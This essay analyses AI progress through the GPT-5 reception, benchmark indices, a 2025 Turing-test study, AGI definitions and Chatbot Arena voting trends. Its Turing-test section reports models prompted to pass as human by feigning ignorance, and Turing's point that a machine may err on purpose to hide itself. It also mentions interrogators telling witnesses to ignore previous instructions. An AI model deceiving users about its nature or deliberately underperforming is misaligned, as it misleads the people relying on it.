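The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes it possible to work out how much this matters. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI explains that the scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 set at 150 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but that equal gaps should in theory be equally impressive. When the index began, five points were worth roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. These are the gaps between GPT-5 and some earlier OpenAI models in the table that Epoch AI published in September 2026:

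| Earlier model | Release | ECI | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o, updated version | November 2024 | 129.4 | 20.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 12.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.9 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 2.5 |

GPT-5's 23.8-point lead over GPT-4 corresponds to nearly five doublings of the time horizon, while its 2.5-point lead over o3-pro corresponds to half a doubling. The smaller lead is uncertain because Epoch's 90% range for o3-pro, 146.0 to 151.3, includes GPT-5's score. The larger lead isn't in the same doubt, since GPT-4's range ends at 130.1.

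Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, it would have risen 2.2 points in the 58 days between o3-pro and GPT-5. GPT-5 actually scored 2.5 points higher than o3-pro, so a model exactly on trend would have looked just as disappointing by comparison.

More frequent releases make each step smaller even if the technology improves at the same rate. A company that gains 14 points a year can release one model that is 14 points better, or six that each improve on the last by a little over two points. Customers will have the same model at the end of the year either way, but only with the single release will they remember a large jump. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year, while the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. By November 2026 releases were even more frequent.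 TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight from four companies in ten days, a period in which a rate of 14 points a year would add less than half a point.

People who said GPT-4's arrival had felt bigger were probably right about their own experience. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scores 113, so a ChatGPT user who switched from it to GPT-4 gained about 13 points in a day. A subscriber who already had o3-pro gained two or three points from GPT-5. Someone who had used only GPT-4o could gain about 20, but perhaps not on a free account, because Wildeford reported that free users didn't seem to get the extended reasoning that the hardest tests depend on.

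The critics didn't need to raise their standards to be disappointed. Many of them judged GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same way, by asking how much better each was than what they could use the week before. That question is sensible for someone deciding whether to pay for an upgrade, but it was a mistake to treat the answer as a measure of how fast AI was improving, because the rate of improvement also depends on how long ago the previous model came out.

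### What happened next

Newport asked whether AI might be "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". Scores on the index soon rose. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153 in November 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro reached 155 in December, and GPT-5.5 Pro reached almost 162 the following April. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 166, and Epoch has since raised its estimate to 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174.

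The best score therefore rose by 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, a gain that had taken almost 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch changed its statistical method in November 2026, but scores for models stronger than GPT-4 changed by about a point on average, too little to affect this comparison. GPT-5 had the highest score of 136 models when it came out and now ranks 71st of 242.

The change is clearer on some individual tests. The table compares GPT-5's scores with the best scores Epoch listed for any model in November 2026.

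| Test | GPT-5 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 10% | 96% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 22% | 100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25% | 55% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 86% | 97% |

A reporter who looked only at GPQA Diamond could have written another article about modest gains, because GPT-5's score was already only 14 points below the maximum.

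Newport was largely right about where the gains came from. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, and the best other models by only 6. The whole index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and Epoch AI notes that this acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model tries problems and learns from its score. GPT-4.5 is an example of what Newport had noticed. Wildeford describes it as the next tenfold step in effective computing power after GPT-4, yet it scored five points below o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier.

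It's less clear how badly pre-training had stalled. In November 2026 OpenAI published the record of its base models' perplexity, which measures how badly they predict text before post-training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that perplexity has improved over time. That rules out a complete halt, but Newport had claimed only diminishing returns, and slow improvement would be consistent with that.

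He was wrong to infer that tuning could bring only small improvements, at least as benchmarks measure them. One could object that benchmarks are the wrong measure. Wildeford himself had warned that they favour well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, the same tasks on which reinforcement learning works best. An index built from such tests could rise quickly while models became only slightly more useful for everything else.

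Mathematics offers evidence for both sides of this argument. Mowshowitz credits Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, and says Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If his account is right, the improvement is more than incremental. It would also fit Newport's argument, because mathematics is the field where answers are easiest to check.

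Evidence from ordinary office work is less favourable to the optimists. Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, to see whether they could replace its staff. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) concluded "not yet" in *The Epoch Brief*. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newest models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, had not met its standard for an employee either. These results support Newport's suspicion that progress is uneven, but they don't show whether usefulness has grown slowly. For that, Epoch would need to know how the models of 2024 and 2025 would have done on the same tasks.

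GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, got much the same reception as GPT-5. It scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Yet most of the reactions that Mowshowitz collected were negative. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and Altman admitted that OpenAI had more to do to make its models "nice to work with". A company can make a model more capable and less pleasant to use in the same release, so a bad reception is weak evidence of a slowdown.

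### Three separate claims

In August 2025, people often treated three claims as one: that GPT-5 had fallen short of what OpenAI promised, that AI progress was slowing, and that language models would never lead to AGI. A person could consistently accept any one of them and reject the other two.

OpenAI fell short of its promise of a system that "just works", because the router failed at launch. Altman's 2024 forecast has held up better, since a 25-fold increase in time horizon is fairly close to a 36-fold one, and he never said that GPT-5 would be far ahead of o3. Neither assessment depends on the quality of later models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which came 15 months after the launch.

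Of these claims, only the claim that progress was slowing can be tested against later results, and it has held up badly. There was already evidence against it in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored close to the existing trends on both METR's measure and the index. Since then the best scores have risen at least as fast as before. Someone could still argue that real usefulness has grown slowly, as Marcus suggested, but they would need to support that with a measure of usefulness.

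The claim about AGI is much harder to test. One of Newport's readers complained that his title confused AI with language models, because AI as a whole could improve enormously even if language models did not. Language models could also keep improving for years and still lack something that general intelligence requires. The scores since 2025 don't rule that out, and people disagree about what would count as AGI.

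But Marcus had presented GPT-5 as evidence that scaling would not lead to AGI. If one model's small improvement supports that view, a gain of 24 points over the next 15 months should count against it. He could reply that the later gains came from post-training and better tools, so they do not vindicate scaling. That reply would also weaken his original argument, because GPT-5 was probably not a scaled-up model either.

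## The Turing test and the claim that AGI has arrived

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) refused to define "machine" and "think" by how people commonly use the words, because then an opinion poll could settle whether machines can think. He proposed a game instead, to try to avoid arguments about what counts as thinking.

A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who asks them both typed questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

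Turing's sample questions covered poetry, arithmetic and chess. When the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, the witness waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621. The right answer is 105,721. Turing did not comment on the error, but he pointed out that slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man who was pretending to be a machine. A machine pretending to be a man may need to make mistakes on purpose, because fast, accurate arithmetic would give it away.

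Turing admitted that a machine might think and still lose the game, because its thinking was so unlike ours. He called this a very strong objection, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play well.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. He expected that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The 70% figure was only a forecast. Turing did not write that a machine which reached it would be thinking, and he called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

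### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Researchers have often used a simpler version of the Turing test, in which the interrogator talks to one witness and says whether it is human. When the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen used this version in 2024, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. Turing's three-party version should be harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it with a real person. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

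Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party version with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Interrogators exchanged messages with a human and a machine at the same time on a split screen. After at most five minutes, they said which one was human, how confident they were and why. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

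Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with two prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. The persona prompt added a character, a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, and instructions to answer mostly in fewer than five words, leave out full stops and not pretend to know much about the world. They chose this prompt because it did best in a trial of five prompts and seven models. For comparison, they also tested a version of ELIZA, Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, and GPT-4o with the plain prompt.

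The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators did not pick it as the human significantly less than half the time. GPT-4.5 and Llama both passed in both groups when they had the persona. Turing's forecast was easier to meet, since it only required interrogators to be right at most 70% of the time, and so to choose the machine at least 30% of the time. Both models reached 30% overall even with the plain prompt, about 25 years later than he expected. ELIZA came within three percentage points of that figure among the Prolific participants,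 which is a good reason not to treat his forecast as a pass mark.

If interrogators could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have chosen it as the human about half the time. With the persona, they chose it 73% of the time, so reversing every verdict would have correctly identified the machine in nearly three games out of four. Interrogators were evidently responding to a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the humans, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. Llama, at 56%, was closer to being indistinguishable.

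One objection is that the persona prompt accounted for most of GPT-4.5's success. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by about 15 points, and adding the persona raised its result by another 37. Jones and Bergen considered whether the people who wrote the prompt therefore deserve the credit, but called this "a distinction without a difference", because people also wrote ELIZA's rules and a developer could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. That seems right if the question is whether software can pass for a person. It is less convincing as a defence of the test as a measure of intelligence, because the prompt worked partly by making the model seem to know less and write less, and an interrogator can't learn much about anyone's reasoning from replies of under five words.

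The ELIZA effect is another old objection to the test, and ELIZA's 23% gives it some support. But many of the interrogators who judged ELIZA human did so because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". People now have firm expectations about how chatbots behave, so a program can seem more human just by behaving differently.

The interrogators also rarely asked the sort of question Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the witness reacted, or tried tricks such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who noticed that a witness did not know something any AI would know. Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures how humanlike a machine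 seems, and that intelligence is now only part of seeming human.

They suggested longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers. These changes could well make the test better, but also harder than the one Turing described, which lasted five minutes and had an average interrogator.

### Why the result drew little notice

Deni Ellis Béchard wrote in Scientific American that GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test "barely made the news", according to Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025). Béchard took this as a sign that people keep moving the goalposts for intelligence. His remark is an impression, not based on a count of articles, but one might have expected a test that had been famous for 75 years to attract more attention.

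Discounting is one possible explanation. People who had regarded the test as a milestone may have decided, once a machine passed, that it meant little. The interrogators' questions fit this idea. Turing considered arithmetic and chess suitable topics, while interrogators in 2025 asked about feelings, jokes and what someone had done that day. Jones and Bergen suggest that as computers mastered logic and numbers, people came to see social intelligence as the hardest part of being human to imitate. But an interrogator could also avoid arithmetic for the practical reason that everyone knows computers can do it.

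The other explanation is that many experts had rejected the test long before. Critics argued in 1964 and again in 1995 that human judges are too easily fooled. John Searle argued in 1980 that no amount of successful behaviour could prove that a machine understands anything, and Ned Block raised related doubts the following year. By 2009 one count had reached more than 800 claims and counter-arguments about the test. Anyone who held Searle's view in 1980 could dismiss the 2025 result without changing their standard.

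The two explanations probably apply to different people. Published doubts explain the reaction of many philosophers, but most of the public had never read them and had another reason not to be surprised. By March 2025 anyone could have spent more than two years talking to ChatGPT, and a formal test that confirms what people already suspect is not big news. To tell these reactions apart, someone would have had to ask people before the result what they would conclude from it, and nobody seems to have done that.

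By October 2026 the result had become a starting point for other questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that current models can pass and examines whether they have anything that deserves to be called understanding or thinking. Turing's second prediction has done worse than his first, since anyone who speaks of machines thinking can still expect to be contradicted. Much of the argument is now about "artificial general intelligence", a phrase he never used.

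### Four definitions of AGI

IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that people define AGI by benchmarks, internal workings, economic impact or "vibes". Older criteria were more concrete. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes this prediction. It also describes the "coffee test", often credited to Apple's Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's home.

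Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known formal definition in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. One that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The measure also has no threshold above which an agent counts as generally intelligent.

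OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a high bar, because a system has to do most paid work better than people do, and with little supervision.

Researchers at Google DeepMind divided the route to AGI into levels by how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "Competent" AGI is at least as good as the median skilled adult at such a range of tasks. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), the DeepMind researchers rated the leading language models of the time as "Emerging", and no system had reached "Competent".

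Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. They took ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, mathematics and memory, and weighted them equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, an ability almost any adult has.

| Definition | Bar for AGI | Autonomy | Physical tasks |
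|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | None, only a score | The agent acts alone, towards a given goal | Could count, like any environment |
| OpenAI's charter | Better than humans at most valuable work | Required | Count, as the charter is worded |
| DeepMind's levels | At "Competent", the median skilled adult | Rated separately | Excluded |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult, across ten abilities | Not scored | Excluded |

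A model could therefore meet one definition and fall far short of another. A model that matched the median professional at every desk job, but needed someone to start each task, would be a Competent AGI on DeepMind's scale and would not meet OpenAI's definition.

### The exchange in Nature

In February 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI was already here. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) informally defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They wanted to judge machines as people judge each other, by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving. In their view, no single test would be decisive, but evidence would build up across many.

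Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers. The first, the Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert level, covers gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, the superhuman level, requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They said that the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and that hardly any people reach the third.

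They also said that general intelligence need not be perfect, cover every ability, work like a human mind or exceed one. "The debate often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence," Eddy Keming Chen told Johnson, who wrote about the article for the university.

Much of the article answers objections, some of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and its commenters quote. To the objection that language models have no bodies, Chen and colleagues replied that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's disability did not make him less intelligent. They said a model that acts only on request is like the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent and still wait for questions. They noted that people have false memories too. To the objection that models need far more data than children, they replied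 that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

The chess example works for a skill that someone has finished learning, but less well for general intelligence. Many people consider the ability to learn new things part of general intelligence, and DeepMind's levels explicitly require it. If two people play equally well but one learned in a tenth of the time, most of us would expect the faster learner to do better at a game neither has seen.

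Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus wrote a reply, which Nature printed in a short version, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), and Marcus published in a longer one, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argued that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and colleagues had replaced this with good performance on tests. Capraro had written more bluntly in a tweet (summarised in *AGI has NOT been achieved*, 2026) that people who claim AGI has arrived "shift the definition of general intelligence".

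They then argued that two systems can give the same answer for very different reasons. In one experiment, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models tended to stay confident. The finding is useful, but it does not show that behaviour is a bad guide to intelligence, because confidence is also behaviour, and the researchers detected the difference by asking for more than a verdict.

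Quattrociocchi and colleagues also pointed to modest economic effects, citing an estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years and evidence that only a minority of firms were seeing significant returns. Both date from 2025 and depend on how quickly companies adopt AI as well as on what it can do. They listed weaknesses of current models, including difficulty with long chains of reasoning, and played down some proofs of open mathematical problems because the models had mostly recombined known techniques.

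The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave a better version of the argument from behaviour in the comments at Daily Nous. He wrote that a big enough look-up table could in principle give the right typed answer to anything, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He compared judging intelligence to judging fruit in a shop. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been working hard on convincing fakes. On this view, it isn't prejudiced to demand more evidence from a machine than from a person, because we already know that the person is the same kind of thing as us.

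Maudlin is right that a machine's origin matters, but the look-up table shows only that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. Chen and colleagues could accept that, because they were arguing from accumulated evidence. Maudlin allowed that such a table might be larger than the visible universe. A language model is vastly smaller, so it can't have stored an answer to every question and must be doing something else. Whether that counts as intelligence is still in dispute.

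### Checking the two sides against older texts

Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard. Chen and colleagues say that critics ask more of machines than of people, such as perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries. Each side accuses the other of moving the goalposts, and the older texts partly support both.

Turing's approach mostly supports Chen's position. He judged a machine by its conversation, without asking how it produced its answers. But he was writing about thinking, and never claimed that a machine that did well in his imitation game could do almost everything a person can. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the Comment, criticises Chen and colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same.

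Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but it supports their argument less than they suggest. The definition rewards success across many environments and gives simple ones the most weight, so a model that makes silly mistakes on easy tasks would lose a lot of its score. That supports their emphasis on reliability. But the score depends only on the rewards an agent earns, however it works inside, so the definition doesn't support their complaint that similar outputs can come from different processes. It also doesn't require an agent to set its own goals, although they list a lack of persistent goals among the failings of current models.

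Defining AGI by economically useful work is also an older idea than they suggest. They describe it as a recent attempt to reframe AGI, in parallel with growing commercial incentives. But OpenAI's charter used this definition in 2018, two years before GPT-3, so nobody wrote it to fit an existing model. And when the physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, he meant systems that could take over almost any industrial or military job that needs human intelligence.

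Chen and colleagues also call the demand for a body a bias that people seem to apply only to AI. But Minsky wanted a machine that could grease a car long before language models existed, so the demand wasn't invented to exclude them. People later restricted AGI to cognitive tasks, which made it easier to reach. That change may have been sensible, as the example of Hawking suggests.

The article's standard also seems to loosen as it goes on. "Almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" is very demanding, and olympiads and exams cover only some of those tasks. Storing new long-term memories is a cognitive task, and GPT-5, released six months earlier, scored zero on it in Hendrycks's test. In a related comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story noted that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but then rejects one human ability as an unfair requirement because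 it is too human.

Neither side has clearly moved its own goalposts. Marcus was already arguing in his 2019 book with Davis that statistical pattern recognition was not enough for robust generalisation. His co-authors and Chen's group may have abandoned earlier definitions, but neither the reply nor the Comment mentions any. The two groups picked different older standards, and each treated its own as the original. Of the definitions in the table, only the one from Hendrycks and colleagues has both a threshold and a published score for a recent model, and that score was well short of AGI.

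### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing beforehand, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival, and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*, from the Israeli site ynet, reports that when asked for his own view, he said he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI.

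The headlines omitted some of these qualifications, as in Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials. A reader who saw only a headline could easily have mistaken the opinion of OpenAI's president for a company announcement that AGI had arrived.

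OpenAI's leaders did not agree on whether the term AGI was useful. Days before the launch, Sam Altman had called it "a very poorly defined term" and at best "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* describes a more cautious post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about how hard the results are to interpret. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called Astra AGI, but he had already said in March that AGI had been achieved. He also has an interest in the claim, because Nvidia sells the chips that these models run on.

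The Swiss newspaper Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* objected that nobody can refute a claim of AGI as long as AGI is a feeling. ARC Prize runs the puzzle test on which Astra scored 99.9% in one set-up and 62.7% in another. It said that the result was not proof of AGI, because its puzzles are closed and rule-bound in a way the real world is not.

The claim looks weakest against OpenAI's own charter, which defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task where its predecessor had taken 75. It scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate work with several steps. These results show progress towards doing paid work with little supervision, but they do not show that Astra meets the charter's definition.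 Brockman either lacked the evidence for his claim or was using a looser definition than the one his company wrote eight years earlier.

That would be moving the goalposts by lowering the standard before the machine has met it and then declaring success. People complain about this less often than about raising the standard.

### What a definition is worth

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft both had a financial interest in how AGI was defined. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and could use OpenAI's technology in its own products, but its licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board had the right to decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft had reason to want a strict definition, because under a loose one OpenAI could have kept its most valuable models for itself.

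In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. This definition was strict, but it measured profit rather than intelligence. A company could make that much from a very popular narrow product, or build a machine as clever as any person and lose money running it.

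OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025 to require an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI. These changes left both companies with less to gain from arguing over the definition of AGI. According to Brockman, the AGI trigger no longer existed by the time of the Astra launch.

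With the trigger gone, an OpenAI executive could say that AGI had arrived without starting a licence dispute, and the publicity was still valuable. Siegler took this cynical view, writing that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it. The timing fits this view but doesn't show what Brockman was thinking. He may have avoided such statements while they had legal consequences and said what he believed once they didn't.

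Commercial pressure can also make companies avoid the term "AGI", because a company that has promised AGI and is not close to achieving it has good reason to stop using the term. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* describes companies moving away from "AGI" towards supposedly loftier goals, and gives the critics' explanation that language models can't reach AGI.

This helps explain why both sides in Nature blamed commercial interests. Chen and colleagues thought industry leaders had set the bar too high by using profitability to judge intelligence, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues thought commercial incentives had helped lower it. Both can happen, because a company buying an AI system to replace staff wants it to be reliable every time, and the seller gains from calling it generally intelligent as early as possible.

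The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, reject the debate over whether AGI has arrived because, in their view, the term never named a definite goal. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart make the related argument in *Unsocial Intelligence* that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values and assumptions. Someone who cares about replacing labour will want a different definition from someone who wants to understand minds, and a better test won't settle which definition is right.

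This is a strong objection to claims that AGI has or hasn't arrived when the speaker doesn't define AGI. It is less convincing against particular definitions. The definition in OpenAI's charter is vague about which work counts and how to measure it, but GPT-3 plainly did not meet it and a system that ran most companies unaided plainly would. When Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era, they could have asked him which jobs made up "most economically valuable work" and how Astra compared with the people who do them.

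## Experiments on whether people's standards rise

Caplan and Hofstadter published their views of AI before it surprised them, so anyone can check whether they changed their standards afterwards. Most people leave no such record, so researchers need other ways to test whether the public's standards rise. They can have many people judge the same models at different times, or tell some people about advances in AI and compare their answers to questions with those of people who weren't told.

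The largest study of repeated judgements is a November 2026 preprint. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on chatbot answers. (This is a different Chen from those who tested ChatGPT's versions in 2023 and argued in *Nature* that AGI was here.)

### Votes on frozen models

The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare language models for free. A visitor types a request, and two models answer it side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site chooses the models and hides their names until after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence the result.

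Voters make a relative judgement when they choose A or B as the better answer, and an absolute judgement when they choose "Both are bad", meaning that neither answer is good enough.

LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site, published a log of votes that ends on 14 August 2024. Chen and colleagues started from 1 May 2023, two days after the site added the "both are bad" button. They kept only votes that compared two frozen models. A model counted as frozen if it was a dated version that its company promised not to change, such as GPT-4's version of 14 March 2023, or if its developer had published the finished weights (the numbers set during training). They excluded 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that could refer to a changing model. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

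They describe a vote with a simple threshold model. Suppose a voter thinks the two answers have quality q₁ and q₂, and accepts an answer only if its quality is at least r. The voter clicks "both are bad" when

max(q₁, q₂) < r

and otherwise chooses the better answer. If a voter would give the answers 6 and 4 out of 10 and accepts anything from 5 up, the first answer wins. If the voter's standard later rises to 7, the same two answers get "both are bad".

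The button records only that neither answer was good enough, so the same vote could have other causes. The voter could still accept a 5 but read the better answer more carefully, notice an invented fact, and give it only 4. Or the request could be harder, so both models answer it worse.

Chen and colleagues compared votes on each pair of models only with earlier or later votes on the same pair. They gave each pair its own base rate of "both are bad" votes and estimated how much the rate changed each month across all the pairs. A simple average over all votes would have been misleading because the site kept adding better models, which could lower the overall share of "both are bad" votes even if people were becoming harsher about every model.

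### More rejections, the same ranking

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024 alone, it rose by 1.91 points a month.

Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Some pairs were small open models, but one was GPT-4's June 2023 version and Claude 2.0, two of the strongest models of that year. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month.

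These pairs are important because few others lasted so long. Of all the votes, 92% came in 2024, and a typical vote was on a pair that the site had offered for only about two months. The long-run trend therefore comes from joining many short, overlapping records. Measured that way, the share for a given pair was 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023. Among the few pairs that people judged over at least six months, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its size.

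The additional rejections replaced votes for one answer or the other, while ties hardly changed. When voters picked a winner between models of noticeably different strength, they chose the stronger one about two-thirds of the time. That share had no trend in 2024. Within the margin of error, it could have changed by up to 1.9 points in either direction over seven months, while the share of rejections rose by about 14 points. It was less stable in 2023, falling by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes on a small set of models.

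The stable ranking in 2024 is evidence against careless voting, which would have moved choices towards 50–50, and against a company having quietly made one model worse, since that model would have started losing more often. The ranking doesn't rule out harder requests, which could make both answers worse without changing which is better.

Psychologists have long found that relative judgements are steadier than absolute ones. Deciding whether an answer is good enough requires a standard from memory, which can change, while comparing two answers on a screen does not. Standards can fall as well as rise. In an online labour market that Chen and colleagues mention, clients' average ratings of workers rose sharply over the years without a matching rise in quality.

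### Other explanations for the rise

Chen and colleagues tested whether something other than the voters had changed. The table shows the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes for different groups of votes, with 95% margins of error calculated from their reported standard errors.

| Votes counted | Points a month | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 | ±0.4 |
| Easy English requests with no follow-up | 1.30 | ±0.3 |
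| Requests that recur often | 1.61 | ±1.9 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 | ±0.4 |
| Models with steady answer length | 1.16 | ±0.3 |
| All votes, allowing for every change to the web page | 1.03 | ±0.6 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 | ±0.3 |
| Same voter, same pair of models | 2.30 | ±1.3 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 | ±0.3 |

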